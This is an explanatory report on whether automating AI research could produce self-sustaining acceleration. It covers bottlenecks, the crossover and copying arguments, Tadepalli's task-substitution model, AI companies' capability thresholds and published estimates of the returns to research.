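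Models also need data to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues discuss an argument by Beren Millidge that most apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data. If so, some of the biggest gains can happen only once. After a lab has removed the duplicated and useless text from its web data, for example, it can't gain much by doing so again. An AI system that cleaned up all of a lab's data in a month would cause a large jump in ability, but progress would then return to its normal pace.

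Labs could use AI to write new training data, but Zhang and colleagues describe research on "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the variety of the original data. This risk is smaller where a computer can check the answers. For example, AI systems can generate programming exercises and keep only the solutions that work, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help design better practice environments of this kind. A shortage of data would then mainly hold back abilities that are hard to test. Some researchers expect data to be less of a problem because better algorithms often let a model learn more from the same data.

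### Easy gains running out

AI agents can also exhaust the improvements within their reach. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research to picking apples from a tree. A person can reach every apple, given enough time, while a robot picks faster but reaches only the lower branches. The apples left on the tree are the low ones that neither has picked and the high ones that people haven't picked.

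Suppose robots can reach 60 per cent of the apples and, for the same money, pick them ten times as fast as people. The lab should first spend only on robots. Once they have picked about 56 per cent of all the apples, finding the last apples within their reach costs so much that people become the better investment again. Getting that far with people alone would have cost about three times as much. But the robots don't permanently speed up the lab, because from then on each dollar spent on people removes the same percentage of the remaining apples as it would have before the robots arrived.

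The models in the last section describe all past progress with one number, so a hundred small adjustments can be worth as much as one deep discovery. That isn't true here, because the small adjustments leave the high apples where they were. Running the robot twice also doesn't produce twice the progress.

Results from early 2026 are consistent with this. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for about two days on training a small language model. About 20 of the roughly 700 changes it tried helped, and together they cut training time by about 11 per cent. In a public competition to speed up the training of a similar model, two contributions made with AI cut the time by about 1 per cent each, whereas Muon, a new training method that people invented, cut it by 21 per cent. Cunningham and Shetty estimate, very loosely, that agents at the time could find improvements worth between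 a week and a month of skilled human work before they ran out. AI systems have become more capable since, so that estimate is out of date, but agents may still run out of improvements in the same way.

An AI that has run out of discoveries it can make can start making them again if it becomes more capable, and better AI research makes it more capable. The process sustains itself if, without human help, each generation improves the next by more than it was itself improved. Measured by time horizon, each doubling would have to cause more than one further doubling in the next generation. This depends on how many discoveries are just beyond the AI's current ability. If there are too few, progress could stop even if a more capable AI could make many more, and a few human discoveries might be enough to get it past the gap.

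The threshold is a level of ability, but that level depends on how many improvements to AI remain and how hard they are to find. It also differs between parts of AI research. Agents can cheaply test thousands of ways to prompt a model, so many improvements to prompts are easy to find. Testing whether a new model design works at full size takes a long and expensive training run, so more of the improvements to model design are hard to find. Some areas have little room for improvement at all. For example, if a program already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, no improvement can more than double that speed.

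### How more chips and money could lift the limits

Each of these limits depends on some input staying fixed. But better AI helps engineers design better chips, and it earns money that companies can spend on chips and data. More chips allow more experiments and larger training runs, which can use algorithms that need that scale. A burst of software progress that ended for lack of compute could then resume.

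In the simulation described in the last section, Davidson and colleagues combined loops of this kind and got explosive growth. They also found that bottlenecks don't prevent this growth if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. How much a bottleneck matters therefore depends partly on the speed of automation, since a scarce input slows growth less if AI soon learns to supply it.

The slower loops may be more likely to keep progress accelerating. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a probability of about 50 per cent that the software loop would be enough by itself, about 65 per cent for the chip technology loop, where AI designs better chips, and about 80 per cent for the chip production loop, where AI helps to build more of them. These figures are judgements, and they assume that AI has already automated AI research.

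One of the economic loops that Cunningham and colleagues describe does not need better algorithms, because extra training compute alone makes AI more capable. A single company could run this loop without noticeably affecting the wider economy. But AI companies currently get most of their money from investors, so the loop depends on investors' expectations as well as AI revenue, and it could stall if investors lost confidence. Local opposition can also interrupt it. In the United States, developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects for this reason in the first three months of 2026.

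Whether hardware delays a software explosion depends on how quickly companies can build more of it. In one set of scenarios, Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that the supply grows by 25 per cent a year. If companies have eight times the compute they need when software reaches the AGI marker, hardware never delays his weakly supercritical scenario. If they have only twice what they need, it delays superintelligence, and if they have three-quarters of what they need, it delays AGI too.

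At his growth rate, a hundredfold increase takes about 18 years. The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown much faster, by about 3.3-fold a year according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that pace, the same increase would take about four years, but much of the recent growth came from rising investment, which may not continue. 80,000 Hours suggests that the loops outside software could take five to 20 years to transform society, compared with a few months for the software loop. If the process depended on both, software might progress rapidly each time a large supply of new chips arrived and more slowly while companies built the next one.

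## One researcher's ability or the whole field's

People give two main answers to how capable a lab's AI systems must be, with given chips and methods, before progress sustains its own acceleration. One is that AI must contribute more to AI research than everyone else working on it. The other is that a system as good as one researcher would be enough, because the lab can copy it. At a lab with 1,000 researchers, the amount of research work AI has to do could differ a thousandfold between these answers.

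### When AI outweighs everyone else

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the first answer, which he called the crossover, in his book *Superintelligence*. The crossover is the point after which an AI system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from people's work on it. Those people include the project's staff and anyone elsewhere whose work the project can use. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, Bostrom pictures a system matching one human, then reaching the crossover, and only later matching the whole of human civilisation.

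The argument for the crossover depends on how much of the research AI does. Suppose AI does 1 per cent of the research into improving it. If it becomes twice as productive, total research rises by 1 per cent, which is too small to notice. If AI does half the research, the same gain raises the total by 50 per cent, and if it does nine-tenths, by 90 per cent.

Most companies are a long way from this point. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its searches 10 per cent faster. If its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05 per cent of its working time, and its next improvements arrive 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback would become noticeable only if Google's products also organised its employees' thoughts, fed them and drove them to work. An AI lab is better placed because its product can do the kind of work needed to make the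 next version.

But the crossover and the start of self-sustaining acceleration are different points, and which comes first depends on r, the returns to research. If human and AI labour simply add up, and better software only provides more copies of the same AI researcher, progress accelerates by itself once AI supplies more than 1/r of all research effort.

| r | Share of research effort AI must supply | AI labour needed, relative to the human staff |
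|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 91% | 10 times |
| 1.2 | 83% | 5 times |
| 1.5 | 67% | 2 times |
| 2 | 50% | Equal |
| 3 | 33% | Half |

The two points coincide only if r is 2, and if r is 1 or less, no amount of AI labour is enough.

Bostrom's own model allows a system to pass the crossover and go on improving at an ordinary pace. The model sets the speed of progress equal to the effort applied to a system divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. Hoffman shows in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* that if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, even an AI that supplies nearly all the effort improves by only the same amount every year.

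The crossover is easier to reach for the AI industry as a whole than for a single lab, because the work of AI systems at every lab then counts toward it. A lab whose researchers read other labs' papers and buy other companies' chips depends on far more people than it employs. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Hanson's review of Bostrom's book criticised the idea that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the world. A commenter on the post adds that many projects attract more money and talent without ever producing most of their own inputs.

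Even a very capable AI might choose to depend on the outside economy. In Hoffman's simplest example, intelligence depends equally on software, which the AI writes for itself, and hardware, which it has to buy. To gain intelligence as fast as possible, it spends half its effort on software and half on earning money for hardware, whatever the hardware costs. Its progress depends partly on what other people pay for its work.

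### Copies of one researcher

It takes more than 20 years to raise and educate a researcher, but a lab can copy a program in minutes. A single AI system that matched one researcher would add only one researcher's work. If the lab could run 10,000 copies, they would outnumber its human staff, even though the system was no smarter than before.

Forethought expects something like this. It argues that shortly after AI can do all the work of AI research, labs will be able to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. One reason is that training a model takes far more computation than running a single copy, so the chips that trained the first such system could then run a great many copies of it.

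The number of copies a lab can run depends on how many chips each one needs. Suppose a lab sets aside 100,000 chips to run copies of an AI researcher. If each copy needs ten chips to work at human speed, the lab can run 10,000 copies. They can work all 168 hours of the week, while an employee works about 40, so they put in the hours of 42,000 people. But if an equally capable AI needs 10,000 chips per copy, the lab can run only ten copies, which put in the hours of 42 people.

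The first system to match a researcher may well be expensive to run. Many recent models work best when they compute for a long time before answering, so a lab might first reach the level of a good researcher by spending heavily on each copy. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* made a similar point about Bostrom's suggestion that a project could greatly expand a new human-level system by buying more hardware. The commenter argued that if extra hardware were cheap and useful, the project would probably have bought it before reaching human level. Another commenter replied that a system might suddenly become able to use resources that were useless to it before, but conceded that this sudden change would need an explanation.

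Making one researcher ten times as fast helps more than having ten researchers work in parallel, because it avoids duplicated work and the delays of coordination, although experiments don't run any faster. Copies of one system may duplicate each other's work more than people do, because they have the same training and might think of the same ideas. A lab could reduce this by giving each copy different instructions or further training in a different speciality, but nobody knows how well that would work with thousands of copies.

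It is also unclear which researcher the AI has to match. Ten thousand copies of the best researcher in the field would be much more valuable than 10,000 copies of a new graduate. The copies of the graduate might help a lab a great deal with routine work but never think of the most important experiment.

### Many weak researchers and one strong one

In the models that produce r, all research labour is interchangeable, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that if this were true, some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

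The students could still run tests, tidy code and check data, which would leave Radford more time for the work that only he can do. Tadepalli's model similarly divides AI research into many tasks, all of which people can do but only some of which AI can do. AI can improve in capability, which is the share of tasks it can do, and in efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Extra copies of the AI add labour only on the tasks it can do.

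The lab assigns people and chips to tasks so as to get as much research done as possible. Let L be the human staff, X the AI labour measured in researcher-equivalents, and a the share of tasks AI can do. Substitution, σ, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for too little on another. The total research capacity, R, is

R = [a^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

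as long as AI labour is plentiful for the tasks it can do, which means that a is no more than X/(L+X). If AI can do more tasks than that, people help with some of them until every task gets the same amount of labour, and R is simply L + X.

Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61. Since this is below 1, neglecting one task holds back the rest. Suppose AI labour is worth ten times the human staff and AI can do half the tasks. With L equal to 1, the first term in the brackets is 0.321 × 0.229, or 0.074, and the second is 0.321. Their sum is 0.395, and raising it to the power of −1.564 gives 4.3. The lab therefore does 4.3 times as much research as its human staff did alone, with 11 times the labour. The table gives other cases.

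| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to the human staff | 10 times the staff | 100 times the staff | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 | 68 | 367 |
| 99% | 2 | 11 | 101 | about 134,000 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, increasing AI labour from ten times the staff to an unlimited amount raises research from 4.3 to just 5.9 times the original level, so extra copies do little to make up for the tasks AI can't do. But when AI labour only equals the staff, research is the same whether AI can do half the tasks or nearly all of them, because there isn't enough AI labour to cover more. Adding one researcher-equivalent of AI labour to a staff of 1,000 raises research by about 0.1 per cent, however many tasks it can do.

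These results depend heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for the tasks of AI research. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from an economic model of AI automation and considers values from 0 to 0.83. If AI can do half the tasks and AI labour is unlimited, research doubles when σ is 0 and rises 59-fold when σ is 0.83. People who agree about what AI can do could therefore still disagree thirtyfold about how much it helps research.

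### Why full automation isn't needed

In Tadepalli's model, progress sustains its own acceleration only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles two quantities. The first is the AI labour that a fixed number of chips supplies. The second is the most research the lab could do with unlimited AI labour, a ceiling set by the tasks that only people can do. With σ at 0.61, the ceiling doubles when the human-only share of tasks shrinks by about 24 per cent, for example from 50 to 38 per cent.

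Neither kind of progress can make up for a lack of the other. Suppose a lab's AI can do half of the research tasks and supplies ten times as much labour as the staff. If AI labour doubles but the AI learns no new tasks, research rises from 4.3 to 4.8 times its original level, and each further doubling adds less. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the slow parts of a process come to dominate its cost as the other parts get cheaper. If the AI instead learns to do 60 per cent of the tasks but AI labour stays the same, research rises to 5.9 times its original level. Learning more tasks can never raise research above 11 times that level, because the same chips have to cover all of them.

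If both happen together, research rises to 7.1 times the original level, 65 per cent more than before. If the next doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, it will arrive in about nine-tenths of the time, so progress is accelerating while people still do two-fifths of the tasks.

Research can keep accelerating without people ever dropping out, because its ceiling rises without limit as the share of the work that only people can do shrinks towards zero. Each time that share halves, the ceiling rises 5.9-fold. At a share of 50 per cent the ceiling is 5.9 times the research the human staff would do alone, at 25 per cent it is 35 times, and at 12.5 per cent it is 207 times.

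This result depends on the human-only share shrinking forever. But some tasks may never be automated, perhaps because AI lacks the judgement for them or because the law or the lab's managers require a person to do them. If 5 per cent of tasks always needed people, research could never exceed about 2,200 times its original level with σ at 0.61, or 20 times with σ at 0. Chips or ideas would probably run out before research reached the first limit, but the second could end an intelligence explosion early.

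Tadepalli's model still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within each task, so an AI that chose research directions better than any person would count as a large amount of ordinary labour on that task. He acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. The model also leaves out the computing power used for experiments, so it addresses only whether AI labour could replace human labour quickly enough. In his own calibration, efficiency has the narrower margin of the two requirements.

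### Where AI companies draw the line

Several AI companies have published frameworks that set thresholds for abilities they would consider dangerous without stronger safeguards, including AI research. The companies chose these thresholds to manage risk, not to locate the start of an intelligence explosion, but the thresholds differ in the same way as the two answers above.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for automated research. The March 2025 version also had a lower threshold (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) has "High" and "Critical" levels for AI self-improvement, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) has two levels for machine-learning research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defined a series of milestones for its 2025 scenario *AI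 2027*. Forethought examines the claim that the critical threshold is full automation.

| Who | Threshold | What it compares AI with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | AI can fully automate entry-level AI research work | One junior researcher |
| Anthropic, 2026 | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs | The whole staff |
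| Anthropic, 2026, alternative test | AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research | Past speed |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | One assistant for each researcher |
| OpenAI, Critical | An AI agent is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | One researcher, or past speed |
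| Google DeepMind, first level | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Past speed |
| Google DeepMind, second level | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | A team |
| AI Futures Project, superhuman coder | AI does research coding 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, with 30 copies for each human engineer, on 5 per cent of the company's compute | The engineers |
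| AI Futures Project, superhuman AI researcher | AI does the best researcher's whole job, with the same advantages in speed and numbers | The best researcher, copied many times |
| Forethought | AI can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company | Every job in the field |

Some of these definitions may already be out of date. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework after one of its models neared the critical threshold for cyberattacks. An earlier commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that the second version didn't specify what OpenAI would do about Critical capabilities.

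OpenAI's High level is close to the copying argument, with one AI assistant for each researcher. If an engineer counts for as much as a researcher, AI labour then equals that of the human staff. In the formula above, this doubles the lab's research if AI can do at least half the tasks, and raises it by about 50 per cent if AI can do a fifth of them. Either gain is substantial, but would sustain its own acceleration only with a high r or rapid improvement afterwards.

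The AI Futures Project considered superhuman AI coders that would match 30 times as many engineers working 30 times as fast, or 900 times the coding labour. It estimated that they would speed up algorithmic progress only about fivefold, because people would still have to choose the experiments and the experiments would still need chips. The project's next milestone adds research judgement, which copying a good programmer doesn't supply.

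Anthropic's alternative test is based on the pace of AI progress rather than on what AI can do. It requires Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities to advance as far in one year as they otherwise would in two. For example, if training compute and algorithmic efficiency would otherwise each triple in a year, for a combined gain of ninefold, the test would require a gain of about 81-fold in that year. The baseline is the fastest pace that AI progress has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

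Anthropic distinguishes doubling the speed of progress from doubling researchers' productivity. If nothing is lost by working in parallel, doubling the speed of progress takes twice the research effort, so AI would have to contribute as much labour as the human staff. Anthropic's test would then be met at roughly Bostrom's crossover. But if doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, doubling the speed takes four times the effort, and AI would have to contribute three times as much labour as the staff.

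A doubling could also be a short-lived jump, so Anthropic adds that the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. This condition comes closest to self-sustaining acceleration, but it is the hardest part of the definition to check because it requires a forecast.

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed another kind of threshold. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company wants AI developers to agree on a series of capability levels and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. It suggests measuring the levels partly by perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts text. Perplexity is easier to compare between companies than research ability. But it describes a single model, so it is the same whether a lab can run ten copies or a million.

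### Where the crossing could fall

The copying argument is right that going from one AI researcher to a whole workforce can take only more chips and money, with no further increase in ability. The crossover argument is right that the workforce has to be large compared with the human one before its improvements matter much to the next round. Neither argument shows how hard the next round will be. The crossing could fall in any of three places, depending on that difficulty and on how tasks fit together.

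The threshold could fall below the ability of one researcher. AI might be unable to run a research project from start to finish but still do most of the separate tasks cheaply and in huge quantities. In the example above, progress was accelerating when AI could do 60 per cent of the tasks, which would be too few for a human to keep a research job. This requires AI to keep learning new tasks quickly, people to be free to concentrate on the rest, and ideas not to get harder to find too fast. A lab that waited until an AI could qualify for a research post would then notice too late that the threshold had been crossed.

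The threshold could fall between one researcher and the whole field if AI matches a good researcher while copies are still expensive. Suppose r is 1.5 and a lab has 1,000 researchers, so it needs AI labour equivalent to 2,000 researchers to cross the threshold. If the first system to match a researcher supplies only 100 researcher-equivalents, the lab needs a 20-fold gain in efficiency. If the cost of running a copy halves every six months, this takes about two years and two months, and the system might not become any more capable in that time. More chips would shorten the wait, and a lab that already had 20 times as many would cross the threshold almost as soon as it had the system.

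The threshold could also lie above both one researcher's ability and the whole field's. If r is 1.1, AI labour has to equal ten times that of the human staff, so AI could match the entire field and still fall short. The same could happen if people still had to do a few tasks that depend on rare judgement, or if experiments used up all the available chips. If r is below 1, even full automation would bring only a temporary burst of progress, unless AI also produced better researchers or earned the money for more chips.

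## Estimates of the returns to AI research

In the last section, a lab with an r of 2 crossed the threshold once AI did as much research as its human staff, while a lab with an r of 1.1 needed AI to do ten times as much as its staff. Published estimates of r run from about 0.8 to 4, and most of their ranges include 1, so they don't settle which of these labs is more realistic.

### Working out r from past progress

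Nobody has seen AI do all of AI research, so economists estimate r from the years when people did it:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

If efficiency doubles every eight months and research effort doubles every year, efficiency doubles one and a half times for each doubling of effort, so r is 1.5. Economists usually write these growth rates as natural logarithms, so a quantity that doubles in a year has a growth rate of 0.69, and one that triples has a rate of 1.10.

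The formula is correct only if efficiency has grown at a steady rate. Extra research effort then exactly offsets ideas getting harder to find, so the ratio measures how quickly they get harder. The ratio understates the true r if growth is speeding up and overstates it if growth is slowing down.

Suppose the true r is 1, nothing is lost by working in parallel, and effort and efficiency have both been growing at a rate of 0.4. Investors then double the growth rate of effort to 0.8. The growth rate of efficiency also rises, but takes several years to catch up. It averages about 0.55 over the first two years, so an economist who used only those years would estimate r at 0.68. Some real estimates could have this error because they use data from the hiring boom that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

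Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, call the evidence for steady progress quite weak. They had only an average growth rate for software, not yearly measurements. They also suspect that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Leaving out AI's own contribution causes an error in the other direction. If AI systems did some of the research, an economist who counts only people will underestimate how fast research effort grew and therefore overestimate r. Tadepalli assumes that AI's share was small in the years he studied, but this will be harder to assume for recent data. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

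### The published figures

Tadepalli collects several estimates and compares them with his own. Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs, while Davidson and Houlden used data on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill studied vision and language models, and measured research effort by the number of published papers. Forethought combined evidence from several fields with its own judgement.

Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure of research effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget. Spending on computing grew at a rate of 1.3 and staff at 0.85. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight, so research effort grew at about 1.15. Efficiency grew at about 1.1, which makes r about 0.96.

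| Estimate | Evidence | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, with OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 | None |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models, with staff at leading labs | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, with published papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
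| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, with published papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | Several fields, plus judgement | None | 1–4 |

The widths of these ranges aren't directly comparable, because Ho and Whitfill's ranges cover 90 per cent of the probability and Tadepalli's covers 95 per cent of his simulations. He calculated the range for chess from the standard error that Erdil and colleagues reported.

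Forethought also cites estimates from less closely related fields, including 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for problems such as allocating resources) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. It estimates about 4 for algorithms in general, by dividing a typical improvement of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in the number of American programmers and computer-science graduates. Forethought warns readers to be especially sceptical of this last figure.

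### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about who counts as an AI researcher. Counting only a lab's own staff leaves out the academics whose papers they read. Counting only papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as "residual connections", which let information skip past some of a model's layers. The transformer uses them, and the idea owes much to work in computer vision.

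The choice of measure for research effort can change r fourfold. Tadepalli reports that staff at the leading labs have grown by about 140 per cent a year since ChatGPT's release, and research and engineering staff across the sector by about 23 per cent. With his figure for efficiency growth, r is 1.07 if effort is measured by staff at the leading labs, but it would be about 4.4 if effort were measured by staff across the sector.

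Neither count is clearly right. Labs do use outside ideas, although many may not work in very large models. But an r of 4.4 would apply only if AI multiplied the research of the whole sector. If AI multiplied only one lab's research, that lab would still get outside ideas at the old rate, so the total research it draws on would grow by less.

Economists also disagree about how fast efficiency has grown. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate of threefold a year for the main stage of training. For all software progress, they list one estimate of 3.5-fold a year and another, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, of tenfold. If research effort triples each year, threefold progress gives an r of 1 and tenfold progress an r of 2.1.

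Forethought's range is high partly because it includes reasonable guesses about gains that the usual measurements miss. Better scaffolds and better fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a finished model to particular uses) multiply the benefits of better basic training, and Forethought thinks that counting them could raise r by up to a factor of two. It suggests another factor of up to two for new abilities, since the measurements mostly track reductions in the compute needed to do things that earlier models could already do.

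Even a perfect estimate of r from past data might not apply to an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill point out that the Jones model was meant for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. In an intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers could grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. No field has ever grown that fast, so nobody has been able to check whether r would stay the same.

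### Holding the chips fixed

All the estimates for AI come from years when labs were also getting more chips. In a software intelligence explosion, labs would have to improve their software without more chips, which could make r much lower.

Ho and Whitfill estimate the effect of holding chips fixed from labs' budgets. If a lab spends its money sensibly, the last dollar it spends on chips should help as much as the last dollar on people. If chips take two-thirds of the budget, they then account for about two-thirds of the benefit when both inputs grow together, and labour accounts for the other third. Doubling labour while chips stay fixed therefore raises research effort by only about 26 per cent (2 to the power of one-third is about 1.26). Ho and Whitfill accordingly divide every estimate of r by three, which lowers the highest from 1.89 to 0.63 and puts the others further below 1.

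Forethought cuts its estimate of r by less, from 1–4 to about 0.5–2. It argues that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a lab can run more experiments on the same chips. If each doubling of efficiency doubled the number of useful experiments, a fixed supply of chips wouldn't reduce r at all. But if useful experiments had to be about as large as the biggest training runs, being able to run more small ones wouldn't help, and even dividing r by three might not be enough.

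Past improvements in algorithms may also have been unusually easy to find. Forethought notes that each new generation of hardware let researchers try algorithms at sizes nobody had tried, and they may have found the easy gains at each size. If hardware stayed fixed, researchers would have no new sizes to explore.

Experiments could narrow these estimates. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Managers could be wrong, but they make this judgment every time they set a budget. Testing whether discoveries still work in the largest models would be much harder because it requires enough chips to train one.

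### Two returns instead of one

In Tadepalli's model, the returns for AI labour ("efficiency returns") and for the ceiling set by human-only tasks ("capability returns") must both be above 1.

The efficiency returns are the same as r, except that he focuses mainly on how much compute labs need to run AI researchers, not to train them. He averages four estimates of how fast efficiency grows.

| Evidence | Growth rate | Gain per year | Weight |
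|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running freely downloadable models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware | 1.17 | 3.2-fold | One-half |
| Computation needed to train language models, 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 2.7-fold | One-sixth |
| Computation needed to train image-recognition models | 0.92 | 2.5-fold | One-sixth |
| Gains in training language models that are the same at every size | 0.09 | 1.1-fold | One-sixth |

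The weighted average is 0.92. Staff at the leading labs grew at a rate of 0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year, so the efficiency returns are 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07.

This result depends on the weights. The price of running a model is the most relevant evidence, but the data cover only a few models over a short period, so Tadepalli gives it half the total weight. Using it alone would raise the efficiency returns to 1.36. Giving all four estimates equal weight would lower them to 0.92, and the condition would not be met.

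The capability returns take more steps:

1. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures time horizons on a set of mostly software tasks. The length of task that leading models complete half the time has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is a growth rate of 1.93.
2. Some of that growth came from more training computation. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent to better software, which leaves a growth rate of 0.89.
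3. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. From how long METR's tasks took people, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the remaining human-only work. That work therefore shrinks at a rate of about 1.16.
4. With σ at 0.61, the human-only share has to shrink at a rate of (1 − 0.61) × 0.86, or about 0.335, for the ceiling to keep up with staff growth of 0.86. The actual rate is 3.45 times as fast (before rounding), so the capability returns are 3.45.

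The third step is the weakest. Tadepalli used 96 tasks that METR had timed people doing, but he fitted his curve only to the 15 that took more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, so he has to assume that the same curve holds for research projects that take weeks. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks.

The estimated capability returns stay above 1 under either of two pessimistic assumptions, but not under both. If Tadepalli had fitted the curve to every task longer than an hour, they would fall to about 1.4. If he had instead set σ to 0, so that extra work on one task could never make up for too little on another, they would be about 1.3. With both changes, they would be about 0.5.

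### What the 49 per cent means

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations to see how much these uncertainties matter together. Each simulation used a random value for every input, drawn from a range he had chosen, and calculated both returns.

| | Main estimate | Middle simulation | 95 per cent of simulations | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
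| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The middle simulation has much lower capability returns than the main estimate because some of his ranges extend further below the values in his main estimate than above them. For example, he uses 0.61 for σ in the main estimate, but his range runs from 0 to 0.83.

Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of the simulations. This is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and he says it isn't the probability of a software intelligence explosion. He thinks the data are too noisy and too focused on the past to support a precise probability. The figure would be close to half for almost any wide range centred near 1. Like the range of 0.45–2.52, it shows that the main estimate is near the threshold and that the uncertainty is large.

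The simulations also leave out the compute that experiments need. Tadepalli puts the growth rate of research effort at 1.15 when it includes experiments as well as staff. Using that rate would lower the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80.

His more useful result is that the rate of efficiency growth is the most important uncertainty. Knowing the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. The rest depends on how the inputs combine. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth met both conditions, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

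By contrast, knowing exactly how fast time horizons are growing would remove almost none of the uncertainty. In this model, they usually grow fast enough for an explosion anyway, although they get a lot of attention as a sign that one is approaching. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of the simulations, so a fall in the cost of running models would be more informative.

For the same reason, Tadepalli suggests that a government trying to prevent an explosion should aim to slow efficiency gains. On his main estimate, lowering the efficiency returns by about 6 per cent would be enough. But the government wouldn't know the true value of the returns, and if it were at the top of his range, the government would have to lower them by 60 per cent.

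### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Tadepalli asks where progress would eventually lead if recent trends continued, whereas Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop is strong enough now. For the loop to be strong enough, the product of their three terms must be above 1: the return to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to efficiency.

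They estimate the return to research, r, at 1. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the two inputs they count, research staff and the compute used for experiments. Because both inputs grew at the same rate, their relative weights don't affect the estimate. They leave out the compute used to run AI researchers because they don't know how much labs spend on it. They think its share was still small, though it has been growing quickly.

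Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Past models gained about 4.5 points for each doubling of training computation. The researchers assume that an increase in algorithmic efficiency raises the score as much as an equal increase in computation, which gives a response of 6.5 on their scale. Gaining one point therefore takes about 15 per cent (1 ÷ 6.5) more efficiency.

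If r is 1, it takes 15 per cent more research effort to make algorithms 15 per cent more efficient. So the loop sustains itself if a model that scores one ECI point higher raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so by this test Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

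Nobody has measured that directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. That is well below 15 per cent, so on these figures the loop wasn't sustaining itself.

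### How much depends on r

Cunningham and colleagues don't try other values of r in this calculation, but for a given r, the gain needed from each ECI point is 1 ÷ (6.5 × r).

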